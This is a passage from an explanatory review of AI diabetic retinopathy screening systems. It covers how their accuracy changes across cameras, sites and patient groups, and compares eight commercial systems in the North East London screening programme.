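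An in-person examination is not always a better standard than a photograph. Dow and colleagues re-examined some of the system's apparent false alarms. In some photographs they found haemorrhages that the examining specialist had not recorded, and in others they found nothing to justify the positive result.

Some disease also lies outside the area that the camera covers. In Hunfeld's study, IDx-DR gave 26 patients a milder grade than the ophthalmologist who examined them did. For 23 of those patients, an ophthalmologist who saw only the photographs also gave a milder grade than the examination. A better classifier would probably not have caught most of these cases, but wider photographs might have.

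The patients also differed. The German centre treats people admitted to hospital for diabetes, and about half of those in Hunfeld's study had type 1. The Dutch study covered people with type 2 diabetes in primary care, where more of the referable disease is likely to be close to the cut-off and therefore easier to miss. This could explain why sensitivity was 79% in the Dutch study and 90% in the German one. But the studies also differed in reference standard, use of drops and possibly software version, and the published figures do not show how much each difference contributed.

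### Why developers' own tests tend to look better

*The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* reports that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 91.1% in its developer's test, which covered more than 100,000 patient visits. No algorithm in the VA comparison came close to both figures. The VA's lower cut-off for disease explains some of that gap, but developers' tests also tend to give better figures for more general reasons.

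Lee and colleagues point out that many earlier studies removed poor photographs or excluded people with other eye diseases. Researchers who don't work for companies also select photographs. Review Education Group's *AI Screening for DR Shows Promise with Good Quality Images* describes a test of IDx-DR and another product on only those patients who had good photographs taken without pupil-dilating drops. Its authors acknowledged that this could underrepresent older people and those with small pupils.

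Developers often test a classifier on photographs from clinics, cameras and patient groups similar to those in its training data, and may choose an operating threshold that suits those photographs but can work less well elsewhere. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reported a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 95% for RetCAD. At the manufacturer's setting in Karlsburg, RetCAD's sensitivity was 70%, with almost the same specificity. IDx-DR, tested on the first study's patients, had a higher sensitivity than RetCAD, at 99%, but a lower specificity, at 69%.

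Companies can also choose which tests to enter and which results to publish. The 18 companies missing from the VA comparison may have had good reasons, such as cost, but any that expected to do badly had little incentive to take part.

For IDx-DR, the gap between the developer's trial and later tests is less clear. Measured sensitivity was higher at Stanford and Karlsburg than in the trial, and lowest in the Dutch study, whose authors include Michael Abràmoff, the founder of IDx. The Stanford study was not fully independent either, since one author held stock in Digital Diagnostics, as IDx is now called. The share of patients who got a result changed most clearly between the trial and routine use.

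A manufacturer could object that some of these tests used its product outside the conditions on its label. This objection is strongest for Karlsburg, where Hunfeld and colleagues departed from the US label by including patients as young as eight and people who had already had laser treatment, and by using a second camera for some patients. They also did not allow eye drops or retakes after a rejection, although the original trial had allowed both.

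The VA comparison is open to a similar objection, because most of the algorithms were designed for photographs taken without dilating drops and Atlanta used drops for everyone. But Lee and colleagues told the companies the referral cut-off in advance and offered details of the camera and image format so that the companies could adjust their software. Drops also usually make photographs clearer, so they may not have put the algorithms at a disadvantage.

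The objection is much weaker at Stanford, where Dow and colleagues chose patients to match the FDA label and used the authorised camera. The main departure from the original trial was that patients did not receive dilating drops, which many primary care clinics cannot give. A clinic that cannot give drops should plan for a quarter to a third of its patients to leave without a result, unless someone can read the rejected photographs.

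## Why a change of camera can lower sensitivity: experiments on distribution shift

When a retinal system does worse at a new site, several things have usually changed at once, as they had between the two Veterans Affairs hospitals. Experiments on stored photographs can help separate the causes, because researchers can keep the network fixed and change the images. They call the general problem distribution shift, meaning a difference between the images or patients used to develop a classifier and those it is later used on.

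### What changes between cameras and sites

Cameras differ in resolution, field of view, contrast and colour balance. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, photographed the same patients in southern India with the portable Optain Resolve (8 megapixels, 50-degree field of view) and the desktop Topcon NW400 (16 megapixels, 45 degrees). Camera software may also compress the files, which discards fine detail. A microaneurysm, the earliest sign of disease, can be only a few pixels wide, so lower resolution or heavier compression may remove it from the image.

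Other differences come from the clinic and its patients. Photographs taken without pupil-dilating drops tend to be darker, and older patients have more cataracts. The prevalence of the disease also varies, as does its severity among those who have it.

Datasets also differ in how graders outline lesions. *Look at What Matters* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the outlines that experts had drawn in three public datasets. With all the photographs resized to the same width, the median outline of a microaneurysm covered 78 square pixels in one dataset but only 12 and 21 in the others.

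Public datasets usually mix these causes. According to *A generalizability analysis framework for bias resilience in convolution neural network*, the photographs in Messidor-2 were taken with a Topcon camera and those in IDRiD with a Kowa. But Messidor-2 was also collected in France and IDRiD in India, so a drop in accuracy from one dataset to the other can't be attributed to the camera alone.

### Images, prevalence and labels

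Shifts in images, prevalence and labels affect different accuracy figures.

| What changes | Sensitivity and specificity | Area under the ROC curve | Predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, such as darker photographs from a new camera | Can change | Can change, but may not | Can change |
| Prevalence, with equally severe disease | Stay the same | Stays the same | Change |
| Labels, such as graders who refer milder disease | Measured values can change | Measured value can change | Measured values can change |

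*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) shows that a change in prevalence also worsens calibration, the match between a network's predicted probabilities and how often disease is present.

Prevalence rarely changes alone, though. A clinic with less disease may also have milder disease, which is easier to miss whatever the camera.

A change in the labels can make the software appear to get worse even if its score for every photograph stays the same, as happened with IDx-DR in the Dutch study that used two grading scales.

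### When every score falls by the same amount

Suppose a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for healthy eyes and 2 for diseased eyes, and the operating threshold is 0.72. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi(2 - 0.72) = 90\%, \qquad \text{specificity} = \Phi(0.72) = 76\%$$

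The clinic buys a new camera that takes slightly duller photographs, and every score falls by 0.5. The means are now 1.5 and −0.5, but the threshold is still 0.72. The table shows the effect on 10,000 people, 12% of whom have referable disease, with each person treated as one eye.

| | Old camera | New camera | New camera, threshold reset to 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 78% | 90% |
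| Specificity | 76% | 89% | 76% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Missed, of 1,200 | 120 | 261 | 120 |
| False alarms, of 8,800 | 2,075 | 979 | 2,075 |
| All results that are correct | 78% | 88% | 78% |

The number of missed cases more than doubles, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not change. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, and subtracting 0.5 from every score leaves their order unchanged. The clinic is now operating at a different point on the same curve, which the AUC alone cannot show. The share of correct results even rises, because most people are healthy and the new camera causes fewer false alarms.

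Pooling the two cameras hardly helps. If half the photographs came from each, the AUC would still be 0.915.

A real experiment gave a worse result than the invented example. *ORDER-DR* (Sheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier and chose its threshold on APTOS, a public dataset of 3,662 photographs, then applied the same threshold to 1,744 photographs from Messidor-2. Referable disease meant moderate or worse retinopathy, without macular oedema.

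| | APTOS | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.976 | 0.861 |
| Sensitivity | 94.6% | 41.5% |
| Specificity | 92.5% | 98.5% |

On average, the classifier missed 267 of the 457 photographs with referable disease. Sheng and colleagues call this a "high-specificity operating profile", which is accurate but generous for a screening test that misses more than half the disease. They also tried a much lower threshold, chosen to catch at least 99% of disease in the APTOS validation set. It caught 98.7% on the APTOS test set but only 67.9% on Messidor-2.

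The AUC fell here too, so the classifier had become worse at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. A new threshold cannot recover that part of the loss. In the worked example, if the new camera had instead brought the two means closer together, from 2 apart to 1.5, restoring a sensitivity of 90% would have reduced specificity to 59%.

Other kinds of screening have the same problem. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) warn that new scanners or image-processing software can change a model's clinical performance even when its AUC does not fall.

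### Ten networks that differed only in their random seed

Training a network uses random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called the seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained ten retinal classifiers with the same design on the same photographs from the US and India, changing only the seed for the last stage of training.

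They tested all ten networks on 3,712 images from a standard test set and on 287 from a camera type absent from the training set. The AUC varied more between networks on the unfamiliar camera, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference ($z = 2.47$, one-sided $p = 0.007$). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so the same threshold could give them different error rates there.

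D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for cases where many different networks look equally good on the training data and the standard test. The paper plots the spread in performance across random seeds in multiples of the standard deviation on the standard test, not as a range of AUCs. It therefore shows that the seed affects performance on a new camera, but not how many patients an unlucky seed would harm.

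The ORDER-DR study gives a rough idea of how much sensitivity can vary between training runs. Across three runs, the standard deviation of sensitivity at the lower threshold was 1.2 percentage points on APTOS and 11.8 on Messidor-2. The runs also used different data splits and separately chosen thresholds, so the random seed was not the only cause.

A regulator that approves one trained network has evidence about that network only. If the manufacturer trains it again with the same procedure and photographs, the new network could match the old one on the standard test but behave differently on one of the approved cameras. The regulator should therefore tie the approval to the exact trained weights and require the tests to be repeated on every approved camera after any retraining. Developers can also train several networks and keep the one that does best on a camera left out of training, but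 they then need another camera for a fair final test.

### Training on some datasets and testing on others

*Towards Generalizable Diabetic Retinopathy Grading in Unseen Domains* (Che, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced GDRBench, a benchmark for this problem that uses eight public datasets. In one test, a network trains on five of six datasets and grades photographs from the sixth, and this is repeated until each of the six has been left out once. In a harder test, the network trains on a single dataset and grades photographs from the others, including two much larger collections.

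| Average AUC | Trained on five datasets | Trained on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.759 | 0.671 |
| GDRNet, the researchers' own method | 0.826 | 0.734 |

GDRNet adds artificial colour changes, blur, halos and spots to the training photographs, gives rare grades more weight and changes how the network learns from each image. When Zhang and colleagues reran it on six datasets with a newer network design, they found a much smaller gain than earlier results had suggested. They measured agreement with the reference grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large mistakes more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Ordinary training reached 0.710 and GDRNet 0.715. Twelve other methods designed to cope with shift scored between 0.679 and 0.725, and five did worse than ordinary training.

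The new method in that paper did better, at 0.761. It bases each grade only on patterns that resemble lesions, so the network is less able to use irrelevant features of the image. Even so, its kappa ranged from 0.551 on FGADR to 0.849 on another unseen dataset. FGADR is the dataset with the unusually large lesion outlines, so different labelling habits may explain part of the gap.

### Retinal foundation models

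A foundation model is a large network that first learns general visual patterns from a huge collection of images, mostly without labels, before developers adapt it to a particular task. RETFound was trained on 1.6 million retinal images, but the evidence so far gives little reason to think that this broad training protects it against a change of camera.

*Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared RETFound with DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million ordinary pictures. After adaptation to APTOS, RETFound's AUC for retinopathy fell from 0.944 on APTOS to 0.725 on Messidor-2. The AUC of the large version of DINOv2 fell from 0.952 to 0.817.

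In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across ten datasets. They left each pretrained network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. General image networks had an average AUC of 0.850 for referable retinopathy, compared with 0.697 for networks trained on eye images, including RETFound. On photographs from a mobile camera, the average AUCs across all the diseases tested were 0.754 for the general networks and 0.592 for the eye networks. Restrepo and colleagues caution that the mobile-camera dataset also has different patients and labels, so differences from the other datasets do not measure the effect of the camera alone.

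*From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) used a Brazilian dataset of photographs from two desktop cameras. The study built classifiers from a smaller relative of RETFound, trained them on the Canon photographs and tested them on both cameras. The AUC for detecting any retinopathy was 0.940 on Canon and 0.946 on Nikon, but kappa for grading severity dropped from 0.692 on Canon to 0.527 on Nikon.

Tang concludes that changing the classifier did not consistently solve the problem, but in the full results, the choice of classifier mattered a great deal for severity grading.

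| Classifier for severity grading | Kappa on Canon | Kappa on Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, best on Canon | 0.692 | 0.527 |
| Support vector machine | 0.662 | 0.716 |

The confidence intervals of the two Canon results overlap widely, so a test on that camera could not reliably separate the classifiers. The classifier that scored higher on Canon did much worse on Nikon. D'Amour and colleagues found the same difficulty with random seeds. The stable AUC for detecting retinopathy is only partly reassuring, because it does not show how sensitivity would change at a threshold chosen on Canon photographs.

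Experts also judged 18.6% of the Nikon photographs inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones, mostly because they did not show the right part of the retina. The difference could be due to the operators or clinics as much as the camera.

Not every change of camera does harm. *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that one system performed uniformly across several cameras. Joseph's team photographed the same Indian patients with a desktop camera and a portable one, and an unmodified network correctly graded 77.8% of the desktop photographs and 75.9% of the portable ones. This is probably the fairest of these camera comparisons because the eyes were the same, although it excludes about a quarter of the pairs because they were not gradable on both cameras. The main problem on the portable camera was false alarms, whereas in the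 worked example it was missed disease.

### More varied training and standardised images

Training on photographs from many cameras seems to help. In GDRBench, ordinary training did better with five datasets than with one, although the test sets were not identical. Google's 2016 classifier was trained on about 50 times as many photographs as the ORDER-DR classifier and had more than twice its sensitivity on Messidor-2 at the same specificity. The reference grades differed between these studies, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference in sensitivity.

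Developers can also add variation artificially. In GDRNet, random changes to colour, brightness and sharpness, used alone, produced about half the improvement. Artificial variation mainly protects against disturbances that developers anticipated. Zhang's method lost only 0.004 of kappa on blurred photographs, but 0.081 without the part of its training that used degraded images.

Image normalisation makes photographs from different cameras look alike before the network processes them. Joseph and colleagues, some of them affiliated with the portable camera's maker, tested this on the paired photographs.

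| Training photographs | Test photographs | Correct on portable camera | Correct on desktop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 69.7% | 78.2% |
| Both kinds | Normalised | 79.2% | 79.1% |

Normalisation alone made the portable camera's results worse, even though the altered photographs closely resembled the originals by standard measures of image similarity. Combining it with more varied training raised accuracy 3.3 points above its original level, or about 18 eyes, but the confidence intervals overlap. A clinic therefore shouldn't assume that photographs that look more alike will be easier to grade.

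### Resetting the threshold on local patients

If a new camera mainly moves the scores up or down, a new threshold can restore sensitivity. At the German centre that compared IDx-DR with RetCAD, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, lowered RetCAD's referral threshold to 0.1 to catch more disease, while accepting more false alarms. RetCAD scores each eye from 0 to 5, and the manufacturer places moderate disease above 2. With the lower threshold, referrals would have risen from 369 to 766 of 1,716 patients, counting those without photographs, and missed cases of severe disease would have fallen from 13 to 2.

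About two-thirds of eyes scored between 0 and 0.1, so a small upward shift in scores could send many more healthy people to hospital. Poschkamp and colleagues warn that the best threshold may differ elsewhere. A clinic can adjust the threshold only if the product reports its score, and IDx-DR reports only categories.

The number of local patients with disease determines how reliable a new threshold will be. Suppose a programme collects $n$ of them and sets the threshold so that about 90% score above it. The true sensitivity among future patients will differ from 90% because those $n$ people are a sample. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a general result that applies here. If the target is $1-\alpha$, the true figure varies around it with a variance of about

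$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}$$

whatever the shape of the score distribution, provided that future patients resemble the sample. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this gives:

| Local patients with disease | Standard deviation of true sensitivity | Chance that it is below 85% | People to screen at 12% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 12% | 420 |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 6% | 830 |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 0.1% | 3,300 |
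| 1,000 | 0.9 points | Under 0.1% | 8,300 |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which keeps true sensitivity between roughly 88% and 92%. Few clinics could collect that many. A clinic with 100 cases could aim for 94% instead, which would leave about a 6% chance that true sensitivity is below 90%. In the worked example, this higher target would lower specificity from 76% to 67%.

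People must also grade everyone in the sample, including those the system would have cleared, or the calculation will leave out the cases it missed. The clinic needs another group of patients to check the new threshold fairly.

Roschewitz and colleagues propose an automatic correction that needs no such grading, because it aligns the new scanner's scores with those from the old one. However, a real change in the patients can look like a change in the equipment. In the worked example, if the camera stayed the same but prevalence rose from 12% to 30%, the average score would rise by 0.36. A simple correction that subtracted this amount from every score would reduce sensitivity from 90% to 82%.

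### A trial run before use

Before relying on a system, a clinic can test it on its own patients in a shadow deployment, alongside normal care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports such a test at two breast screening services in the British National Health Service. After about two weeks, the system was flagging 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers adjusted the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier test on stored images, so the AUC did not show that the thresholds needed adjusting.

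In two weeks, a clinic can detect too many positive results or rejected photographs, but it cannot learn much about missed disease. If it screens 100 people a week and 12% have referable disease, it would need about eight weeks to see 100 people with the disease.

If the clinic is replacing a camera, it can estimate the shift in scores sooner by photographing the same patients with both cameras. If the difference in score between two photographs of one eye normally has a standard deviation of 0.5, fifty patients would be enough to estimate the average shift to within about 0.14, and nobody would need to grade their photographs. Most of the fifty would be healthy, so the clinic would still need some patients with disease to check that their scores had shifted by the same amount.

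Programmes also have to repeat the trial run when their equipment changes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another British breast screening programme, where the manufacturer's threshold flagged 48.3% of women and a locally chosen one flagged 13.0%. The share flagged then roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray machines, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

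## Eight systems on the same patients: North East London and performance by subgroup

Most studies of retinal systems have included too few people with disease to compare ethnic groups. In London, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) designed a study large enough to do so. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, they ran eight commercial systems on photographs from 202,886 consecutive visits to the North East London Diabetic Eye Screening Programme in 2021 and 2022. Unlike the VA researchers, they published each product's results by name.

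The programme serves one of the most deprived and ethnically mixed areas of England. South Asian patients made 39% of the visits, white patients 32% and Black patients 17%. Staff gave everyone pupil-dilating drops and took about 1.2 million photographs, typically six per visit. The clinics used several camera models, but the team removed the technical details stored with each image and did not report results by camera. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about the effect of switching cameras.

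*Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team kept the test independent. Each company packaged its software to run without an internet connection on a secure hospital server. The companies received 6,268 older photographs, without grades, to check that the software gave the same results on the server as on their own computers. They had no access to the main set of photographs, and Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare* confirms that they had no access while their algorithms ran. No company had trained its system on this programme's photographs.

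### Why the study needed 200,000 visits

Proliferative disease is the most urgent kind to find and the rarest, with a prevalence of 0.5% to 1% at these clinics. Fajtl and colleagues calculated how precisely they could measure a system's sensitivity for it in each ethnic group.

| Measured sensitivity | 95% interval, 600 cases | 95% interval, 300 cases | 95% interval, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
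| 90% | 87.3–92.3% | 86.0–93.2% | 82.4–95.1% |
| 96% | 94.1–97.4% | 93.1–97.9% | 90.0–98.9% |

With 100,000 visits, the team expected only 100 to 150 proliferative cases among Black patients. With so few cases, the lower end of the interval could have been five points lower for Black patients than for white patients, even if the system detected the same share of cases in both groups. Doubling the number of visits would reduce that difference to about one point, which the team had agreed in advance to accept. The final data contained 677 proliferative cases in white patients, 672 in South Asian patients and 374 in Black patients, compared with 16 in total in the IDx-DR trial.

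This target concerns how precisely the study measures each group, not whether the system performs equally well in all of them. The chance of detecting a real gap depends on the standard error of the difference. For white and Black patients, with sensitivity near 96%, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{677} + \frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{374}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

A study has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap 2.8 times this size, or roughly 3.5 points. It could easily miss smaller gaps in sensitivity for proliferative disease.

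The published intervals are also slightly too narrow because they assume each visit was by a different person. The visits were made by 126,365 people, and someone with disease in both years could be counted twice.

### What the systems found and flagged

The proposed use is triage, in which the system reads the photographs first and people grade only the visits it flags. A positive result means the system found some retinopathy or could not assess the photographs. The reference standard was the programme's final human grade for the worse eye, and referable disease meant R2, R3 or M1.

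Of the 201,438 visits with complete grades, 24,479 had referable disease. The sensitivity and false-positive figures below exclude the 5,622 visits that human graders judged ungradable.

| System | Sensitivity | False positives among people without referable disease | Share of all visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
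| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

NEC and MONA are at opposite ends of the trade-off between missed disease and human grading work. NEC missed about 325 visits with referable disease, and MONA missed about 3,870. But NEC sent 102,000 more visits to human graders than MONA did, or about 29 for each extra case it found.

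Some of these products are better than others however one weighs missed cases against false positives. EyeArt had higher sensitivity and fewer false positives than both EyeCheckup and DRISTi. Compared with NEC, it missed about 100 more cases but flagged 50,000 fewer visits.

Many of the false positives were people who did have retinopathy. About half of EyeArt's had background retinopathy (R1M0), which the English programme does not refer. Among people with no retinopathy, EyeArt flagged 26%, NEC 61% and MONA 4%.

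England's quality standard for human graders requires a sensitivity above 85% for referable disease and a specificity above 80%. Six of the eight systems met the sensitivity requirement, but only MONA and Remidio met the specificity requirement, and only Remidio met both. The specificity requirement is meant to prevent unnecessary hospital referrals, but in triage a false positive goes to a human grader instead. A system that fails the specificity requirement therefore saves less work but does not necessarily send more people to hospital.

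The study's *Supplementary appendix* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025) gives results for the six products that also had a second operating threshold covered by their European CE mark. At its second threshold, EyeArt kept sensitivity at 95.1% and reduced false positives to 24.3%, so it would flag about 35% of visits. OphtAI flagged a similar share but had lower sensitivity. At its second threshold, EyeCheckup detected only 24% of referable disease and 65% of proliferative disease. A service that bought EyeCheckup for its 95.8% sensitivity would therefore need to check that the supplier had installed the right threshold.

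### Which grades the systems missed

| System | Mild retinopathy with maculopathy (R1M1) | Pre-proliferative (R2) | Proliferative (R3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| OphtAI | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| DRISTi | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Remidio | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| MONA | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
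| Retmarker | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% |

R1M1 made up 76% of referable visits, so it largely determines overall sensitivity. Of MONA's 3,870 misses, about 3,740 were R1M1 and about 60 were proliferative. NEC missed nine proliferative cases.

Human graders disagree most about mild retinopathy and the milder forms of maculopathy, so another grader might also have cleared some of the apparent misses. The programme's later decisions about these patients give a better idea of the harm. Rudnicka and colleagues counted how many of the missed patients with good eyesight the programme later referred to hospital for retinopathy. MONA had missed 70 such patients, 18 of whom were referred urgently, and NEC had missed 10, including four urgent referrals.

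The paper expresses these numbers as shares of 18,887 visits, which makes them look very small. That figure must be the total number of referable visits by people with good eyesight. The paper describes them all as visits that a system had cleared, but no system missed nearly that many. MONA missed about 2,900, so about 2.4% of its misses had led to a hospital referral for retinopathy. The programme rechecked most of the other patients within one, three or six months. If MONA had cleared them, they would have waited at least a year.

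### Photographs that people could not grade

A triage system also needs to flag visits whose photographs human graders cannot read, or the patient may miss the slit-lamp examination that should follow.

| System | Share of ungradable visits flagged | Sensitivity without them | Sensitivity with them | Sensitivity with them, age 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 95.9% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
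| NEC | 83.7% | 98.7% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
| EyeCheckup | 77.0% | 95.8% | 92.3% | 88.3% |
| DRISTi | 64.9% | 87.2% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| Retmarker | 56.1% | 83.7% | 78.5% | 72.3% |
| OphtAI | 56.0% | 89.8% | 83.5% | 74.3% |
| Remidio | 50.9% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 70.0% |
| MONA | 36.2% | 84.2% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

Only three systems stay above 85% when ungradable visits count as cases the system should flag. Remidio, the one product that met both parts of the standard for human graders, falls to 80.3%.

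MONA gave a clear result at nearly two-thirds of the ungradable visits. Google's classifier in Thailand had the opposite problem, rejecting photographs that nurses thought were readable. Some of MONA's clear results may have been correct, since a network might detect enough detail in a photograph that a person finds too poor to grade. This cannot be checked because these visits have no human grade for comparison.

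The effect is largest in older people. Among those aged 75 and over, 6.8% of visits were ungradable, compared with 0.6% among people aged 30 to 44. MONA's sensitivity in the oldest group was 76.2% on gradable photographs and 59.1% when ungradable visits were included.

A simple eyesight test could catch many of these patients. Rudnicka and colleagues also tried flagging anyone whose vision was 6/12 or worse, meaning they must be within 6 metres to read what someone with normal sight can read at 12. With this rule, the 59.1% rises to 86.3%. But false positives in that age group rise from 17% to 47%, and the share of all visits that MONA sends to human graders rises from 23% to 35%. The English programme already collects patients' eyesight results and shows them to graders.

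### Ethnicity, age, sex and deprivation

The paper concludes that the systems performed equitably across groups for pre-proliferative and proliferative disease. Each system's sensitivity for these grades typically varied by less than two percentage points, though differences were larger in older people. The gaps between ethnic groups were wider for referable disease as a whole.

| System | Sensitivity: white | Black | South Asian | False positives: white | Black | South Asian |
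|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| EyeCheckup | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 62.4% | 56.7% | 60.3% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 25.2% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
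| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

Retmarker missed 20% of referable disease in Black patients and 12% in white patients, and DRISTi had a similar gap. Both systems also raised more false alarms in white patients, much like the effect of a lower threshold for that group. OphtAI also detected more disease in white patients, but without raising more false alarms, so it seems to have been better at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones in that group.

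Part of OphtAI's gap between Black and white patients comes from a difference in their mix of disease grades. R1M1, the grade that systems most often miss, made up 79% of referable cases in Black patients and 70% in white patients. If Black patients had the same mix as white patients, the gap would shrink only from 5.0 points to about 4.1.

There are also exceptions among the more serious grades. For pre-proliferative disease without maculopathy, Retmarker flagged 95.3% of 299 visits by white patients but only 79.5% of 161 visits by Black patients. With eight systems and dozens of subgroups, some gaps will arise by chance, but very rarely one this large.

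Age matters more than ethnicity for most of the systems.

| System | Sensitivity, age 30–44 | Sensitivity, 75 and over | False positives, age 30–44 | False positives, 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.0% | 97.9% | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.6% | 97.5% | 32.4% | 56.2% |
| EyeCheckup | 97.1% | 93.7% | 53.2% | 68.1% |
| OphtAI | 92.6% | 85.2% | 20.1% | 35.8% |
| DRISTi | 85.9% | 88.9% | 25.4% | 66.4% |
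| Remidio | 89.7% | 82.2% | 13.5% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 88.5% | 76.2% | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Retmarker | 85.7% | 81.9% | 17.3% | 40.4% |

Seven of the eight systems both missed more disease and raised more false alarms in the oldest patients. A new threshold for older people could reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. For the eighth system, DRISTi, sensitivity and false positives both rose with age.

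All eight systems had lower sensitivity in women than in men, by between 0.3 percentage points (EyeArt) and 4.1 percentage points (Retmarker). Women with referable disease were more likely than men to have R1M1, but every system also missed slightly more R1M1 in women. The systems were all tested on the same photographs, so their results are not eight independent findings. Maculopathy may have been subtler in the women, or human graders may have recorded it more readily in women.

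Deprivation made less difference. MONA had the largest gap in sensitivity, with 85.0% in the most deprived fifth of areas and 81.6% in the least deprived. DRISTi raised false alarms for 52% of people in the least deprived areas and 41% in the most deprived. People in the least deprived areas were more often white, so the ethnic difference may partly explain this.

Such overlaps are hard to separate because the published tables break down results by only one characteristic at a time. White patients were also older, and 26% of their visits were by people aged 75 and over, compared with 11% for South Asian patients. Applying DRISTi's overall false-positive rate at each age to the two groups suggests that age accounts for about 6 percentage points of the 16-point gap between them. In 2024, Fajtl and colleagues planned to use regression models that include several characteristics at once. The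 2025 paper instead compares percentages and graphs, on the grounds that with so many visits even trivial differences would be statistically significant. That is a fair reason not to rely on significance tests, but a regression could still have estimated how much of each gap remains after allowing for age.

### How large a gap is acceptable?

The claim of equitable performance is well supported for EyeArt and NEC, whose sensitivity for referable disease varied by no more than two percentage points across ethnic and age groups. It is much weaker for systems such as MONA and Retmarker when maculopathy is included. High sensitivity limits how much groups can differ, and a system that flagged everyone would have equal sensitivity in every group. NEC's gaps are small partly because it flags nearly three-quarters of visits.

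Differences in false positives matter less for safety here because a person reads the flagged photographs. They would matter more in a clinic that sends every positive patient straight to an eye specialist. Among patients without referable disease, such a clinic using EyeArt would refer 48% of Black patients and 36% of white patients.

Rudnicka and colleagues propose that programmes look at the lower end of the confidence interval for serious disease in each relevant group, alongside the existing standard for graders. This guards against approving a system on too little evidence. However, a system can fail the test for a small group simply because the study included too few of its members, so a programme has to collect enough cases before it can apply the rule fairly.

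The researchers also say that their method complies with BS 30440, a British standard published in 2023 for validating AI in health care. To meet it, suppliers need evidence of clinical benefit, performance, safe use in clinical work and fair outcomes. The standard covers every kind of medical AI, so a screening programme still has to decide how large a difference in sensitivity between subgroups it will accept.

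### What might cause the differences

Poor image quality, from cataracts and small pupils, is the best-supported explanation for the effect of age. Human graders also have more difficulty with older patients. In data from two London programmes covering more than eight years, primary graders recognised active proliferative disease as referable at 99% of visits by people under 30 and 92% of visits by people aged 75 and over. The study of the eight systems did not test cataract or pupil size separately. It also counted both "disease found" and "photograph not assessable" as a positive result, so the extra false alarms in older people could have come from either.

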